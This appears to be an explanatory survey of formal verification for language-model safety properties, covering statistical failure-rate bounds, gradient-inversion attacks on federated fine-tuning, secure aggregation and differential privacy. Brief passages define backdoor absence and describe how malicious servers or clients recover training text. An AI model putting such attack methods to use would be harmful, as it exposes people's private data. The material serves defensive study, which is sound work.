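# Formal specification and verification of safety properties for deployed language models

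## How a safety property of a language model is stated and checked

Formal verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive computation, that a system meets an exactly stated requirement, called its specification. It was developed for safety-critical hardware and software, and researchers are now trying to extend it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan et al., 2023) distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system does what its users need. A model can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification is wrong.

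Much of the work of verifying a safety property comes before any proof, in stating the property precisely. "The model keeps customers' data private" can't be judged true or false until someone specifies whose data, against which attacker, in which version of the system and with what chance of error. Four such requirements matter for deployed models, and *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) lists all four as goals for a single system: that the updates clients send during shared training stay private, that the model carries no planted backdoor, that hallucinations (fluent but false statements) are flagged at a known error rate, and that answers stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. These requirements call for different kinds of statement, and the kind of statement determines what evidence could support it.

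### The model and its training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate a response, the surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, runs the model again on the longer sequence, and stops at a special end token or at a length limit. The probability of a whole response t₁ … tₙ to a prompt p is therefore a product:

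P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

For verification, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines the model as a distribution over complete responses, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Huang and colleagues point out that this distinguishes language models from image classifiers, for which researchers built most existing verification tools. One good response to a prompt does not guarantee that the next response to it will also be good.

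Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or handle insurance claims. Many teams freeze the original weights during fine-tuning and train only a small add-on called an adapter.

Sometimes the data for fine-tuning sits with many owners who cannot or will not pool it, such as a group of hospitals. Federated learning lets them train a common model anyway. One round, in the form that Mohammad and Bayazıt use for adapters, goes like this:

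1. A central server sends the current parameters W to the participating clients.
2. Each client i trains on its own data for a few passes and arrives at its own version, Wᵢ.
3. The client subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W. This is the client update.
4. The server combines the updates, in the simplest scheme by averaging them, adds the result to W, and starts the next round.

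The raw records never leave the hospital, but the updates sent to the server contain traces of them. The server also can't directly check whether a client computed its update honestly.

### The parts of a specification

The object of a safety claim is the part people most often leave vague. It may be a set of weights, a training procedure, or the whole service as users meet it, with its filters and sampling settings. Differential privacy, a bound on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's output, is a property of the training procedure, and nobody can verify it by inspecting the finished weights. A claim about a filtered service no longer applies once someone downloads the weights and runs them without the filter, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues make their guarantees about the weights. Sampling settings can matter too. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds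 for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one prompt from one model at two settings of temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens come up. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The specification must next state the range of inputs, data or attackers over which the claim must hold. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write verification as a universal claim, "for every w in D, R(M(w)) = 1", where D is the set of inputs, M the model and R the test that its output must pass. If D is every token sequence up to length n, its size grows exponentially with n, and a sound verifier that can only query the model from outside must, in the worst case, try every sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. A workable specification therefore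 either restricts D to a set with enough structure to reason about as a whole, or makes a claim about inputs drawn from a stated distribution instead of about every input.

The threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can do. Mohammad and Bayazıt assume three attackers at once: a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct clients' data from what it receives, a hostile group of up to a fifth of the clients, and a user who crafts prompts after deployment. Protection against one may not help against the others. For example, encryption can hide updates from the server's operator, but it doesn't stop a client from encrypting and sending a poisoned update.

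A safety property also needs a predicate, the condition that must hold. "Harmful" has no complete formal definition, so in practice evaluators substitute an oracle, a fixed and decidable test on the complete response. The oracle might be a search for forbidden strings, a program that scans code for known flaws, or a trained classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees hold relative to the oracle. For example, if a toxicity classifier fails to detect threats written in Welsh, even a flawless proof that relies on it does not rule out those threats.

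The remaining two numbers are tolerance and confidence. Tolerance is how much failure the requirement allows, while confidence describes the evidence, specifically how reliably the method of measurement avoids a wrong verdict. Setting the tolerance to zero is often a mistake. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers the requirement that a network's output not depend at all on a secret part of its input. A network trained on data in which the secret correlates with anything else will fail that requirement, typically by a margin far too small to matter. A requirement that allows a small dependence is more useful, but Wurm shows that it is harder to check.

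### Four properties and their kinds

The four everyday requirements can be written roughly as follows. T is a set of possible triggers, and S(x), the perturbation set of x, contains the rewordings of x that count as keeping its meaning.

| Property | Everyday sentence | Formula in outline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of client updates | The server's operator cannot tell what any one client sent | For every feasible attacker: Pr[attacker identifies which of two candidate updates a client sent] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount | Game against an attacker |
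| No backdoor | No hidden phrase switches on planted behaviour | For every trigger τ in T: Pr[bad output on x with τ] ≤ Pr[bad output on x] + β, for random x | Hyperproperty, averaged over inputs |
| Flagged hallucinations | False answers rarely get through without a warning | Pr[answer is false and carries no flag] ≤ α, for random prompts | Property of a distribution |
| Stability | Rewording a question does not change the answer | For every x and every x′ in S(x): answer(x′) = answer(x) | Hyperproperty |

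None of the four is a "safety property" in the narrow sense used in formal methods. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of allowed executions. It is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. The property need not involve danger, and one of their examples is serving requests in order of arrival. For a language model, "the response never contains a customer's card number" fits the definition. Once the model has output the last digit, no later token can undo the violation, and one such transcript is enough to show that the model can break the rule. Nazeri and colleagues apply the same idea by requiring that every continuation of a harmful beginning also count as harmful.

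Stability under rewording cannot be checked from a single transcript. If a model answers "yes" to a medical question and "no" to a paraphrase of it, the fault appears only when the two transcripts are compared. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named this kind of requirement. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a system's runs. Their leading example is noninterference, an old security policy under which the commands of users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. A run is acceptable only if a matching run without those commands is also possible.

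Some hyperproperties can be reduced to ordinary safety properties. If two runs are always enough to expose a violation, a verifier can run two copies of the system in parallel and check an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for any fixed number of copies. Wurm applies the same method to neural networks by duplicating the network and requiring both copies to receive the same public inputs. Stability is easier to check if the tester fixes the reference answer beforehand, because the answer to each reworded question can then be judged on its own.

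Removing possible behaviours from a system never breaks a single-run property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for which it chooses. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, every remaining run was allowed before, but the output now reveals the secret. A service that discards a model's less likely tokens also removes behaviours, so it keeps every single-run guarantee but may lose some guarantees that compare runs.

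Checking for the absence of a backdoor also requires comparing the model's responses with and without the suspected trigger. If the model responds badly to a prompt containing an odd phrase, the phrase may not be the cause, since the model might respond badly without it. A good response shows only that this phrase did not trigger a failure on this prompt. The order of the quantifiers in the definition matters as well. Wurm defines a classifier as backdoored if *some* trigger forces the attacker's chosen class on *all* inputs that carry it. Under the negation of that definition, a model has no backdoor if every trigger fails on at least one input, so a model could pass even if one trigger worked on 999 prompts in a thousand. The version in the table instead limits the trigger's effect on the failure rate, which is closer to what a buyer of the model would want.

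Calibration, which underlies much of the work on flagging hallucinations, is a property of all a model's runs taken together, not of one run or a pair. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A single wrong answer at that confidence doesn't violate calibration, because one in five such answers should be wrong. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a close parallel, a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs. However slow the runs observed so far, enough quick ones could still bring the mean down. Similarly, a finite set of transcripts can make calibration very improbable but can't strictly contradict it, so checking calibration requires statistics.

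Cryptographers define the privacy of updates with a game. In the standard game for encryption, an attacker names two candidate messages, here two client updates. A referee picks one by coin toss, encrypts it and gives the result to the attacker, who guesses which message it was. The encryption counts as secure if no attacker with feasible computing power does noticeably better than blind guessing, which succeeds half the time. This claim covers attacks that nobody has written yet, so failed attacks cannot establish it. Cryptographers instead prove that any successful attacker could also solve a mathematical problem that they believe to be intractable. The guarantee therefore depends on that belief being correct.

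### Proof, certificate, audit and benchmark

A proof covers every input in the specification's range, including inputs that no one has tried. A statistical certificate is weaker. It bounds the failure rate, with a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. In an audit, testers attack or probe the real system to find out how far a claimed guarantee is from holding. A successful attack refutes the claim, while an unsuccessful one shows only that this attack, run with this budget, did not work. A benchmark test yields a score on a fixed list of prompts. The score supports conclusions about other prompts only if the list is a random sample from some population of interest, in which case a statistician can use the results to produce a certificate.

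A verifier is a program that checks whether a property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for verifiers that can return true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues note, but it is not sound, because the search may miss a counterexample. Much red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is likewise complete but not sound when a developer treats a failure to find any as proof of safety.

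A verifier based on a sound method can still have bugs in its code. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark for detecting such bugs. On hard problems there is usually no independent way to tell whether a verdict of "holds" is right. The designers therefore built networks and specifications with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Any verifier that declares such a specification satisfied has a bug. The networks are simple and far smaller than any language model in use.

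### How much a clean test is worth

Most statistical certificates rest on one short calculation. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed distribution, runs the model once on each, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

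For n = 300 this gives U ≈ 0.0099, just under 1%. A model with a failure rate above U would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. U is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. With k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance, and a single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which also bounds the rate from below and splits the 5% between the two ends, so 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1.2%.

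Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, U is roughly 3/n, an approximation that medical statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion trials for a rate of one in a billion. Existing safety benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with one harmful response per thousand prompts would give no harmful responses on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, 59% of the time. AdvBench is adequate for detecting a harm rate of one in a hundred, because a model with that rate would give no harmful responses only 0.5% of the time.

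The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a valid bound over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular model fails less than 1% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to false alarms in detecting machine-written text, adds that the tester must fix the sample size in advance. Someone who stops testing when the results look good needs a different formula.

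Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because benchmark writers tend to produce families of prompts from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ for families of m prompts with a correlation of ρ within each family. If 300 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 158 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 2%. Kaur calls this adjustment rough, but assuming independence when prompts are positively correlated clearly makes the bound too low.

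A bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the test prompts were drawn from. Kaur compared benchmark prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Without an assumption linking the two populations, passing every benchmark prompt does not bound the failure rate in use. Attacks make the problem worse, because an attacker searches for prompts that cause failures instead of sampling at random. Even if a model fails on only one in a million ordinary prompts, there may be a prompt that makes it fail every time.

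*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines proof and sampling for ordinary programs by proving correctness on most of the input distribution and sampling only from the rest. If the remaining region has probability w and the target failure rate is t, about 3w/t trials in that region without a failure are enough. A proof covering 99.9% of the distribution would therefore reduce the trials needed for a one-in-a-million target from three million to three thousand. For a language model, the difficulty is getting a proof that covers anything close to that much of the distribution.

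## What it means for a client's update to stay private

A client in federated learning keeps its text and sends only a numerical update, but it computes that update from the text. If the client takes a single training step, the update is the gradient multiplied by a fixed step size. The gradient lists, for every parameter of the model, how the error on the client's text would change if that parameter moved slightly. Anyone who has the model and the gradient can search for the text that would have produced that gradient, a method called gradient inversion.

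Some information about a client's text can be read directly from the update, without a search. Many models have a separate row of parameters for each word in the vocabulary, and the gradient of a row is non-zero only if that word occurred in the client's text. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns from text messages. The non-zero entries of its update show which words the owner has recently typed.

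### What attackers have recovered

Whole sentences are harder to recover because the attacker also needs the order of the words. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) started with random dummy text, computed its gradient, and adjusted the text until that gradient matched the client's. This worked for short, single inputs but was much slower when a gradient combined several inputs.

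*DAGER* (2024) replaced the trial and error with algebra. For a layer that multiplies its inputs X by weights W to give Y = XW, the gradient of the error L is

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ × ∂L/∂Y

so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the client's own input vectors. If the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token), those sums fill only a thin slice of the available space. A token the client didn't use will almost certainly lie outside the slice. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary, keeps those that fit, and then builds sentences one token at a time with the same test on the next layer. Larger models have larger hidden dimensions, so they leak more from the same batch. The attack recovered batches of 128 sentences almost perfectly from LLaMa-2 7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, but mostly failed at that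 size on GPT-2, where it is 768.

Later attacks work on gradients that mix more text or contain some noise. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates candidate sentences and searches for the small set whose gradients add up to the one observed. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a distance that the attacker gradually reduces. In all of these attacks, the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that another client can also recover training text, using only the combined update that everyone receives. This attacker confirms a few sentences, subtracts their gradients from the total, and repeats the search on what remains.

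| Attack | Model | Text mixed in one gradient | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | BERT | 1 sentence | Three test sentences, nearly word for word |
| *DAGER*, 2024 | LLaMa-2 7B | 128 sentences | Word overlap of 98 to 99.7 out of 100 |
| Li and Li, 2026 | GPT-J-6B | 16 long film reviews | In-order overlap of 76.4 (DAGER: 31.6) |
| Kalikman and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 8 passages of 16 tokens | Word overlap of 92.2 |
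| Shrikanth and colleagues, 2026 | Pythia-160M | 128 short sentences from 4 clients | 100 sentences exactly |

The scores aren't directly comparable, and most of the texts are short. The client-side attack is fully effective only on one family of model designs, and the amount it recovers falls towards zero as the aggregate grows. Training only an adapter reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. DAGER still scored 94 to 95 on adapter updates, and *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) presents an attack designed for the sparser gradients that adapters produce. A server willing to cheat can recover the data more easily. In *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), the server sends out a poisoned model and adapter that embed the client's data in the gradient, then calculates the data directly from that gradient.

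A failed attack is poor evidence of privacy. When Kalikman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each entry of the gradient, DAGER's score on single passages fell from 93.7 to zero, while their own attack's score fell only from 98.8 to 97.4. A company that had tested its system only against DAGER would have concluded that so little noise solved the problem. To rule out attacks that nobody has tried, a developer needs a definition of privacy that doesn't refer to any particular attack. Three such definitions are in common use, and they provide different guarantees.

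### The server cannot read an individual update

Encryption is the most direct protection. The usual standard is indistinguishability under chosen plaintext, which requires that an attacker given an encryption of one of two updates can guess which one it is almost no better than chance, even after requesting encryptions of any messages, including the two updates. A scheme that always encrypted the same update in the same way would fail, since the attacker could request encryptions of both and compare. Secure schemes therefore use fresh randomness in every encryption.

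Encryption protects an update only from people without the key. If clients encrypt with the server's key, the server can read every update but an eavesdropper can't. Clients can use a key that the server lacks, but the server then has to combine updates it can't read. Some schemes, such as Paillier's, let the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Bonawitz and colleagues considered that these schemes required too much computation, and instead used random masks that cancel out when the updates are added.

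### The server learns only the sum

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 2, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so that every result wraps around to a number from 0 to 99. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number: 30 for A and B, 81 for A and C, 64 for B and C. The first hospital of each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it. A sends 5 + 30 + 81 = 116, which becomes 16. B sends 7 − 30 + 64 = 41. C sends 2 − 81 − 64 = −143, which becomes 57. The server adds 16, 41 and 57 and gets 114, which becomes 14, the correct total, even though each number it received looks random on its own.

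Real updates have millions of entries, and phones lose their connection halfway through. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, deal with both problems in a protocol that runs as follows:

1. Each client creates two pairs of keys and publishes the public halves through the server. Any two clients can now compute a shared secret that the server cannot, by a method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement.
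2. Each client draws a further random seed, b. It splits b and its secret masking key into shares, one for each client, so that any t shares rebuild the secret and fewer than t reveal nothing. It sends the shares in encrypted form.
3. Each client expands its shared secrets into long masks, adds or subtracts them as in the example, adds one more mask made from b, and sends the result.
4. If the server might cheat, the clients sign the list of who is still present and check one another's signatures.
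5. For each client that dropped out, the server collects shares of the masking key, so that it can remove the masks left without a partner. For each client that stayed, it collects shares of b. It then subtracts the remaining masks and obtains the sum.

The seed b protects slow clients. If an update arrives just after the server has assumed that the client dropped out and rebuilt its masking key, the mask generated from b is all that keeps the server from reading the update. Honest clients never release shares of both b and the masking key for the same client.

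Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server, even if it pools what it sees with fewer than t clients, learns only those clients' updates and the sum of everyone else's. Their proof describes a simulator, a program that receives only that permitted information and produces a fake record of the protocol. No feasible test can tell the fake record from the real one, so an attacker can't extract anything more from the real one. In their 2016 analysis, the threshold t must exceed half the clients if the server is honest but curious, and rises to two thirds if the server can lie about who dropped out. The 2017 protocol also needs an independent register of clients' identities to stop the server from inventing clients.

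Masking the updates adds a fairly modest overhead. With about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a later construction whose overhead per client grows much more slowly with the number of clients. But the masks prevent the server from inspecting individual updates and filtering out poisoned ones.

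The proof assumes that the mathematical problem underlying Diffie–Hellman is hard to solve, because the masks are expanded from Diffie–Hellman secrets. Truly random masks would be secure even against unlimited computing power. A large quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem and unmask rounds that someone had recorded years earlier. The leading replacements rely on lattice problems, which cryptographers believe, but have not proved, are hard even for quantum computers.

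### The output barely depends on any one person

Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum reveals, or what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as an entire training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

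Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the person's data can neither raise nor lower the probability of any outcome by much. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, one person's participation makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε and δ are both zero, the output doesn't depend on the data at all, so the model has learned nothing from it.

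The δ term allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually set it well below 1/n for n people. They do so because a procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability 1/n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes one person per run on average.

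The guarantee requires no computational hardness assumption, and it still holds after any later processing of the output that doesn't use the data again. It weakens with each further release, since two releases with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ can together leak up to ε₁ + ε₂.

Developers usually train such models with DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training that *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced. At each step, the training program:

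1. draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient g for each example in it;
2. clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g × min(1, C/‖g‖);
3. adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry;
4. divides by the batch size and updates the model.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. Both are necessary. With clipping alone, the output is still an exact function of the data, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences. They recovered none at any noise level they tried. Noise without clipping gives no finite ε, because one unusual example could have a gradient of any length.

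The amount of noise matters too. Kalikman and colleagues still recovered text with a word overlap of 71.1 from single passages after adding noise of 0.001 per entry, which they chose because it left the model's accuracy intact. If the gradient were clipped to length 1, that much noise would correspond to an ε of about 500,000 for a single release, so the attack's success is unsurprising. For comparison, one worked example in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* adds noise to each entry at four times the clipping length (σ = 4).

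That example also shows how much ε depends on the proof. For 400 passes through the data with 1% of it in each batch, the best earlier method of adding up the privacy loss gave ε = 24.22 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The paper's own method, the moments accountant, gave 2.55 for the same training and noise. A reported ε is an upper bound on the leak, so a better analysis can lower it without changing the model.

The 2025 survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* lists a significant loss of accuracy and the amplification of existing biases among the drawbacks of the noise.

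### Examples, users and hospitals

The definition above compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but standard DP-SGD clips each example separately and so protects one example. These guarantees are the same only if each person contributes a single example. If training protects each text message with ε = 0.5, someone who contributed two messages has a guarantee of ε = 1, and someone who contributed forty has ε = 20, which is close to no guarantee. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most evaluations on language models still use a single example as the unit of privacy.

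There are two ways to protect users equally. One is to cap the number of records per user at k, train with example-level protection, and multiply the ε by k. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, combines all of a user's examples into one gradient before clipping, which directly limits that user's total influence. User-wise clipping suits federated learning on phones, where each client is one user and already sends a single combined update.

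Protecting each client as a unit suits hospitals less well. Clipping and adding noise to a hospital's update protects the hospital and all its patients, but if twenty hospitals take part, each supplies a twentieth of the average, and hiding a contribution that large takes a lot of noise. Protecting individual patients takes less noise, but each hospital then has to clip each patient's contribution during its own training, and a patient treated at two hospitals counts twice. A value such as ε = 2 therefore means little unless it comes with a statement of whether it applies to hospitals or to patients.

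### What a given ε allows

The definition converts directly into a limit on guessing. Suppose an attacker studies the finished model and declares whether Anna's records were in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker says yes. If Anna did take part, the probability of S is the attacker's true-positive rate. If she didn't, it is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

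true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table leaves out δ. Its last column applies the same factor to an attacker's odds that Anna took part, which start out even.

| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest justified belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
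| 8 | 2,981 | no limit | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the right-hand side of the inequality is about 30, so the bound doesn't limit the true-positive rate, which can never exceed 1. (Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers caps the rate at 99.97%, which is hardly better.) A large ε does still restrict an attacker who must avoid nearly all false positives. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, ε = 8 limits the true-positive rate to about 3%.

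These limits hold against the best possible attacker, including one who already knows every record except Anna's. Real attackers may be far less successful, but only an audit can measure by how much.

### Keeping one promise and breaking another

Suppose five hospitals use secure aggregation with t = 5, and four of them collude with the server. They can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the fifth hospital's exact update. This is consistent with the protocol's proven guarantee that colluders learn only the sum of the other updates, because here there is only one other update. The client in Shrikanth and colleagues' attack also starts by subtracting its own update from the total. If there were only two clients, that step alone would reveal the other client's update.

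A dishonest server can create this situation on purpose. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), the server sends clients different versions of the model, chosen so that everyone except the target returns an update of zero. The sum then equals the target's update, however many clients take part, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing the total for a parameter only if at least t honest clients contributed to it. However, the server still learns which parameters each client changed, and in a model with one row of parameters per word, that could reveal which words the client used.

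Differential privacy can also fail to protect an update if the server adds the noise after collecting the updates. The published model may satisfy ε = 1 while the server's operator reads every update in the clear. To prevent that, clients can add the noise themselves before sending anything, which is called local differential privacy. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), which describes an attack by a malicious server on classification models, calls this the only robust defence its authors know of. But if 10,000 clients each add enough noise to protect themselves, the sum contains 100 times as much noise as the server would have had to add.

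Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each client adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides the individual updates. With 10,000 clients, the standard deviation of each share is a hundredth of the total's. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) shows how a malicious server can defeat both protections by filling the round with fake clients. If the fake clients send known updates without noise, the server can subtract them from the sum, leaving the target's update protected only by its own small share of noise. The paper advises users to take part only if they trust the server or add full local noise.

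Even flawless encryption and aggregation during training do not stop the finished model from revealing its training data. If the model has memorised a patient's letter, anyone who finds the right prompt can read it.

Differential privacy with any ε small enough to be useful also does not hide facts that hold for the whole population. Suppose the hospitals' model learns that two common drugs taken together damage the kidneys. An insurer who knows that Anna takes both can now infer something about her health, and could have done so even if she had refused to take part. The definition allows this because her own records made almost no difference to the model. More awkwardly, it also allows a model to reveal a secret that many users share. If 500 employees have the same confidential project name in their email, removing any one of them leaves 499 copies, so a model with strong user-level protection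 can still learn the name and repeat it.

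## How a privacy claim is checked

A claim such as "trained with ε = 2" depends on a proof that the training method limits leakage. One program then adds up the leakage over thousands of steps, another draws the random noise, and a company runs everything on its own servers. A mistake at any stage can make the stated ε false, and the model's users would not notice.

### Adding up the loss over training

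Experts sometimes make mistakes in privacy proofs. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed et al., 2024) points to mistakes in commonly used versions of the sparse vector technique, a standard method for finding which of many statistics exceed a threshold. Proofs about training are harder because they have to cover the combined effect of every step.

To avoid the overestimate that comes from adding up each step's ε, many developers track a quantity called ρ, from a variant of the definition named zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A procedure M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every α > 1,

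D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ α × ρ

where D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. One release with Gaussian noise of σ times the clipping length costs ρ = 1/(2σ²). The costs of successive releases add up, and a standard formula converts the total:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Suppose a person's data enters 100 steps, each with σ = 4. At δ = 10⁻⁵, each step has an ε of about 1.2, so adding the ε values gives more than 120. Adding the ρ values instead and converting the total to ε gives about 15.

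The total also depends on what an attacker knows about when each person's data was used. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained the one-billion-parameter language model of that name for 100,000 steps, with noise of only 0.61 times the clipping length. If an attacker knew that a particular text was in a particular batch, the ε for that step alone would be about 11. The stated ε for the whole run is 2, because each batch of about 518,000 sequences was drawn at random from a pool of roughly 13 billion, and an attacker can't tell which steps used a given sequence. That figure holds only if the program draws its batches at random, and a program that shuffles the data once and works through it in order needs a different calculation.

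Phones can't be sampled at random, since they join training only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm that needs no random sampling, for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds so that much of the noise cancels in the running total. Its privacy accounting uses the largest number of rounds any phone joins and the smallest gap between rounds that the same phone joins.

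Better scheduling can improve privacy without more noise. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared two schedules for an English keyboard model after 5,000 rounds. Under the old schedule, a phone could rejoin every six days and take part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. Under the new one, Google first collected 11.8 million uploads and then used 6,500 per round in a fixed rotation, so no phone took part more than three times and the gaps were at least 1,822 rounds. The new schedule reached a ρ of 0.232 with noise of 5.16 times the clipping length, while the old one would have needed 9.54 times to reach the same ρ.

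### Machine-checked proofs and exact noise

The way a computer generates noise can break the privacy guarantee. Textbook Laplace or Gaussian noise can take any real value, but computers usually approximate it with floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. As a result, some outputs may be possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour. Anyone who sees such an output knows which of the two datasets produced it, whatever the ε in the proof. De Medeiros and colleagues note that such approximations have led to critical breaches of privacy.

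The remedy is to draw integer noise with exactly the right probabilities. The discrete Laplace distribution gives each integer z a probability proportional to e^(−|z|/t). If one person can change a count by at most 1, then with this noise added they can change the probability of any published total by a factor of at most e^(1/t). Setting t = 10 therefore gives ε = 1/t = 0.1.

De Medeiros and colleagues wrote this argument, and much of the theory around it, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their library, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof. The proofs show that privacy losses add up across releases and that processing a result later does not weaken its privacy guarantee, for both zCDP and plain differential privacy with δ = 0. They also show that SampCert's programs for drawing discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise produce every integer with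 the correct probability.

That last part is awkward to prove because the programs contain loops with no fixed limit on how long they run. One building block tosses a biased coin until it comes up tails and returns the number of tosses. The team proved that, for each possible answer n, the probability of having returned n is correct after n + 1 passes through the loop and doesn't change with further passes. They also proved two Laplace programs correct, which let them switch to whichever was faster without risking privacy.

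Several things remain outside the proof:

- The operating system has to supply truly random bytes.
- Something has to turn the Lean code into a program that runs. One route relies on 57 lines of unverified C++. Amazon Web Services uses another, which translates the code into Python by way of a language called Dafny.
- The time a program takes to draw its noise could reveal something about the value, and SampCert does not model timing.

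Amazon deployed only SampCert's noise programs, in its service for private statistics. It has not deployed the verified queries, partly because its existing code was part of a heavily optimised database. SampCert's theorems don't cover floating-point noise or the training of a neural network. They therefore don't prove the ε of a language model whose training program adds ordinary floating-point noise, even if the model's privacy accounting uses similar mathematics.

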